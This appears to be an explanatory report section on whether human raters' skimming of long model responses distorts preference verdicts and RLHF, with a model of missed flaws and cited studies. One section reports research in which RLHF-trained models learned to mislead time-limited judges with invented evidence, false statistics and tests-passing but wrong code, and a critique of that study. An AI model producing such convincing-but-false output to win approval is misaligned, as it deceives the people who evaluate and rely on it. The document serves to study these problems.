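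Another solution uses only the raters' verdicts. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, have a model label the same items, then check whether raters still agree with each other after allowing for the model's labels. For example, the model might prefer the first response in 100 comparisons, while two raters each prefer the second in 30 of them. If the raters departed from the model at random, they would both pick the second response in about nine cases. If they both picked it in 20, they were probably responding to something in the texts that the model had not used. Two raters who had copied the model would not show this extra agreement. The check depends on the researcher's model labelling items much as the raters' chatbot does. Raters who skim in the same way would also pass, because they would share their mistakes.

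## How unread passages change the verdict

Skipping a passage matters only if reading it would have changed the verdict. The worry about skimming is therefore an argument with four steps:

1. Raters leave parts of a text unread.
2. The unread parts sometimes contain something that should decide the verdict.
3. The rater would have given a different verdict after reading them.
4. Researchers and developers treat the verdict as a judgement of the whole text.

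If any of these steps fails for a given task, skimming does little harm there. All four are open to objections.

### Where the argument could fail

The recordings that show raters leaving text unread come from short responses. Raters seem to have read 60-word responses to the end, and the coverage of 0.55 in PreferRead partly reflects a strict minimum time per word. For longer texts, time logs are the main evidence. In *JudgmentBench*, 51 lawyers judged legal documents, such as memos and checklists, that a language model had written at three levels of quality. Lawyers who made comparisons saw the three versions of a document in three pairs and took a median of about two minutes per pair. The reported differences and ratios in length suggest that the three versions together had very roughly 4,800 words, which take 20 minutes to read at 238 words a minute. Three comparisons at the median time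 take about six minutes, enough to read 1,400 words at that speed. Unless these lawyers read extremely fast, many of them must have left large parts unread.

Unread text may not affect the verdict, and a bad opening can justify stopping. If a response misunderstands the question in its first paragraph, the rest is unlikely to make up for it. Suppose a rater reads two openings and correctly estimates a 95 percent chance that response A is better. Reading another 1,000 words would take about four minutes and change the verdict in only one case in 20. If the openings are equally good, reading on could change it in half of all cases. A sensible rater would stop early when one response is clearly worse and read to the end when the two are close. Raters in PreferRead skipped more of the responses they rejected, which fits this strategy.

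A good opening is a weaker reason to stop reading than a bad one, because one false claim near the end can make a response worse than its rival, while a good ending rarely makes up for answering the wrong question. Late errors are also more likely in long responses. If every 100 words have an independent 5 percent chance of containing a serious error, a 1,000-word response has a 19 percent chance of containing one in its last 400 words.

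A rater who stops reading for a good reason may still have to score qualities that depend on the unread part, such as accuracy. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* suggests that first impressions influence such scores. In that study, crowdworkers rated some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. They rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt.

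Raters can read a passage and still miss its errors. The article *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study that planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent them to peer reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, the reviewers found about three of the nine. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts who read a model's answers to scholarly questions rarely caught invented citations, and one caught an error only because it involved the expert's own name. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* reports that people find spelling mistakes more easily than errors of meaning, which require them to connect several words or sentences.

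Spending longer may not help much either. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the time people took to check claims correlated only weakly (0.10) with their accuracy. But people may take longer over claims they find difficult, so this is weak evidence that extra reading is useless.

Developers also combine many verdicts, which cancels out errors that raters don't share. Because users skim too, a skimming rater's verdict may be a good guide to which response users will like. It is a worse guide to which response will help them, since a user who skims a response may later return to it and follow incorrect instructions in its last paragraph.

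### A model of a missed flaw

A small model shows how much the position of a flaw could matter. Suppose that one of two responses contains a flaw that should cost it the comparison. The flaw is at position *u*, where 0 is the beginning of the response and 1 is the end. Four probabilities determine how often a rater picks the flawed response:

- *S(u)*, the chance that the rater is still reading at position *u*
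- *d*, the chance that a rater who reads the flaw notices it
- *q*, the chance that a rater who has not noticed the flaw picks the flawed response
- *r*, the chance that a rater who has noticed it picks the flawed response anyway

The rater finds the flaw with probability *d* × *S(u)*. The overall chance of picking the flawed response is therefore:

*P = q − (q − r) × d × S(u)*

The values below are illustrative, because no study has measured all four together. Raters who miss the flaw slightly prefer the flawed response (*q* = 0.6), few raters who notice it pick that response (*r* = 0.2), and raters who read the flaw usually notice it (*d* = 0.8). *S(u)* falls from 0.95 for an early flaw to 0.4 for a late one. A fall is consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that people give more attention to the early part of a response, but the size of this one is a guess.

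| Chance of picking the flawed response | One rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early flaw (*S* = 0.95) | 0.296 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Late flaw (*S* = 0.4) | 0.472 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Majority voting helps a great deal with the early flaw but hardly at all with the late one, because it enlarges the better response's existing lead, which is only 53 to 47 when the flaw is late. To get the same benefit for the late flaw, researchers would need far more raters or would have to make *S(u)* more even, for example by assigning each rater a random sample of the text.

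The table's figures also depend on raters stopping independently of each other. If a dull passage makes all of them stop at the same point, in 60 percent of cases nobody reads the late flaw, and most raters prefer the flawed response. Adding raters would then raise that response's chance of winning towards 60 percent.

If a flaw is equally likely to occur anywhere in a response, only the average of *S(u)* over all positions matters. For raters who read straight through until they stop, this average equals their average reading depth. With an average depth of 70 percent, the chance that a rater picks the flawed response is 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.376, compared with 0.28 if everyone reads to the end.

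Position matters less when flaws are hard to notice. If *d* is 0.3, about the share of errors that the *BMJ* reviewers found, a rater picks the flawed response 48.6 percent of the time when the flaw is early and 55.2 percent when it is late. Even a rater who read everything would pick it 48 percent of the time. Unread passages therefore distort the verdict most when they contain flaws that would be obvious to anyone who read them.

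The verdicts also affect training, because a reward model typically converts the share of comparisons that a response wins, *P*, into a difference in score, ln(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)). If nobody noticed the flaw, the flawed response would win 60 percent of comparisons and score 0.41 points higher than the other response. It scores 0.87 points lower when the flaw is near the beginning and 0.11 points lower when the flaw is near the end. The flaw therefore lowers the score by 1.27 points near the beginning and 0.52 near the end, so training on these scores would discourage early errors about two and a half times as strongly as late ones.

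### Agreement between raters who missed the same flaw

Raters who miss the same flaw can agree on the wrong verdict, so the nearly equal coverage of agreeing and disagreeing raters in PreferRead does not show that skimming is harmless. In the model, two independent raters agree with probability *P*² + (1 − *P*)². The table compares raters who never reach the flaw with raters who read the whole response, keeping *d* at 0.8 and *r* at 0.2.

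| How the flawed response looks to raters who miss the flaw | How much raters read | Pick the flawed response | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better (*q* = 0.6) | Never reach the flaw | 60% | 52% |
| Slightly better (*q* = 0.6) | Everything | 28% | 60% |
| Much better (*q* = 0.9) | Never reach the flaw | 90% | 82% |
| Much better (*q* = 0.9) | Everything | 34% | 55% |

When the flawed response looks much better than the other one, raters who never reach the flaw agree with each other 82 percent of the time and are wrong 90 percent of the time. Raters who read everything agree less, because some notice the flaw and others don't. When the two responses look similar, reading everything increases agreement. Real datasets contain both kinds of pairs, so the two effects can cancel out, and agreement can be unrelated to how much raters read even if skimming causes many wrong verdicts.

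In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, crowdworkers agreed fairly well about which responses contained factual errors (chance-corrected agreement of 0.64). But when the researchers checked a sample of responses themselves in a second experiment, they found more factual errors than the crowdworkers had reported. The first experiment included an attention check, which required crowdworkers to give a lower rating to a response written for a different prompt. More than 97 percent of their judgements passed, but a rater can usually pass such a check after reading one sentence.

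### Length and confidence

Raters who read very little can still see how long each response is, how it is laid out and how confident its opening sounds. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* seem to have relied partly on length. Always picking the longer version of a document would have identified the better one in 99.3 percent of comparisons, while the lawyers chose the better one in 66.9 percent.

The worse documents had been shorter than the better ones. To separate length from quality, the researchers generated new versions of the worse documents that were longer than the better ones by about the same amount. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again with the new versions. They preferred the better document in 43.7 percent of these pairs, down from 70.3 percent.

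A simple calculation divides the original preference into two parts. Suppose that length adds *L* points to the better document's share when it is longer and takes away *L* points when it is shorter, while all the other differences between the documents add *Q* points both times. Then:

*50 + Q + L = 70.3*

*50 + Q − L = 43.7*

This gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0, so length accounts for about two thirds of the lawyers' original preference for the better document. Some of this length effect may be sound judgement, since a longer legal analysis can cover more of the relevant points. The new versions may also have differed in quality.

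In the original comparisons, the size of the gap in length hardly affected how often the lawyers chose the better document. They chose it 64 percent of the time when the gap was under about 340 words and 66 percent when it was over 960. They may have been responding mainly to which document was longer, which they could see without reading either.

Pooling verdicts makes errors more likely when most raters favour the wrong response. If each lawyer had a 43.7 percent chance of voting for the better document, a majority of three lawyers would choose it 41 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 10 percent of the time.

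Length seems to have a smaller effect in ordinary preference data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were slightly longer than rejected ones on average, but that length could not reliably distinguish them. Pairs in ordinary data differ in many ways at once, while the *JudgmentBench* researchers deliberately set length against quality. If raters use length as a substitute for reading, length should also matter more for documents they have no time to read. That would fit the difference between the two studies, but they also used different raters and texts.

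Longer and more confident explanations can also mislead people about whether an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people had more confidence in a model's answer when its explanation was longer, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence also fell when the explanation began with a phrase like "I am not sure". *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. When the model was wrong and gave an explanation without sources, participants answered correctly 17 percent of the time.

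In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers and fewer in the cautious ones. Overall quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed, and factual errors lowered those scores much less than refusals to answer did. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023) found something similar with an early version of ChatGPT. More than half of its answers to programming questions contained incorrect information, which participants overlooked 39 percent of the time. Those who preferred ChatGPT's answers liked that they were comprehensive and used polished language.

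None of these experiments shows that people were misled because they had skipped part of the text.

### Judges with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on judges with too little time. It tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to win human approval, makes the model's mistakes harder to catch. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program.

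The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. An ordinary reader gets through less than a fifth of that in three minutes, even without reading the model's argument. The judges therefore had to skim the passage, search it or trust the argument.

Wen and colleagues compared the models before and after training. They used two reward models for the questions, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because most judges in a pilot study had written only a few simple tests. The table shows how often judges approved wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

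| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models' answers hardly more accurate. The judges were not trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the questions before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs after it. The trained models' arguments were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence, such as false statistics. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. In terms of the model above, training made the flaws harder to notice (a lower *d*), made the answers more attractive to judges who missed the flaws (a higher *q*), or both.

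Wen and colleagues didn't test judges without a time limit, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the problem the time limit caused. But people can answer the questions when they have time to read, since the correct answers came from several people who had no time limit.

Later work has cast doubt on the training. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code for their ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable from what remained, and that the reward model was not given the passages at all. When they repeated one of the question-answering set-ups with a newer model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training.

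Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with human judges, so the finding that hurried judges approved more of the trained models' wrong answers still stands. But it is much less clear that normal training produces such models. The error in the set-up is also relevant to skimming, because a reward model that cannot see the passage resembles a rater who has not read it. Both can reward only how convincing an argument sounds. Even so, when Chandna and colleagues gave the newer model shortened passages again, its accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall.

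### Errors at different positions

The most direct test of the model would place the same error at different positions in a long generated text and measure how often raters notice it. No one seems to have run this test on people reading prose. The nearest equivalent comes from code review, where programmers check each other's changes before accepting them.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files. Without telling them, the researchers had put one bug in the first file and an unrelated one in the last. Half of the participants saw these two files in the opposite order.

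| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Condition that omits one case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" statement | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The effect of position was statistically significant only for the first bug in the table. Taking both bugs together, 34 participants found only the bug in the first file and 16 found only the one in the last, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The first file was also on screen longer, for an average of 8.6 minutes against 6.1 for the last. Yet about three quarters of the participants thought position had not affected whether they found the bugs.

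Participants found 57 percent of the bugs in first files and 40 percent of those in last files. Using these figures for *d* × *S(u)* in the model gives a 37 percent chance of picking the flawed response when the flaw is early and 44 percent when it is late. This 7-point gap is much smaller than the 18-point gap in the worked example. But Fregnan and colleagues excluded people who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the review, which would have removed many of those who stopped early. Reviewers also know that their job is to find mistakes, while a rater choosing the better response may not be looking for any.

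Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same effect in 330,343 real code changes. Of the files that appeared first in a change, 56.7 percent later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5 percent of files in 30th place. The effect is small, and position may not be the cause, because only very large changes have a 30th file. Reviewers did spread their attention more thinly over larger changes, and each additional file lowered a given file's odds of receiving any comment by about 8.7 percent.

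Researchers have tested whether an error's position in a text affects how well language models detect it. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) placed errors at different points in long responses. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was better at spotting errors near the beginning or end than in the middle, while a reward model that only outputs a score did best when errors were near the end. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), models checking financial documents also found errors most often in the final section and least often in the middle. These results are a poor guide to human raters because a person can stop reading halfway, whereas a model processes the whole text before it answers.

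Researchers could test the effect of position by putting the same false claim near the beginning or the end of a 1,000-word response and randomly assigning each human rater to one version. If position mattered as much as it did in Fregnan and colleagues' study, about 130 raters per version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Adding a group that had to read the whole response would show how much of the difference came from stopping early.
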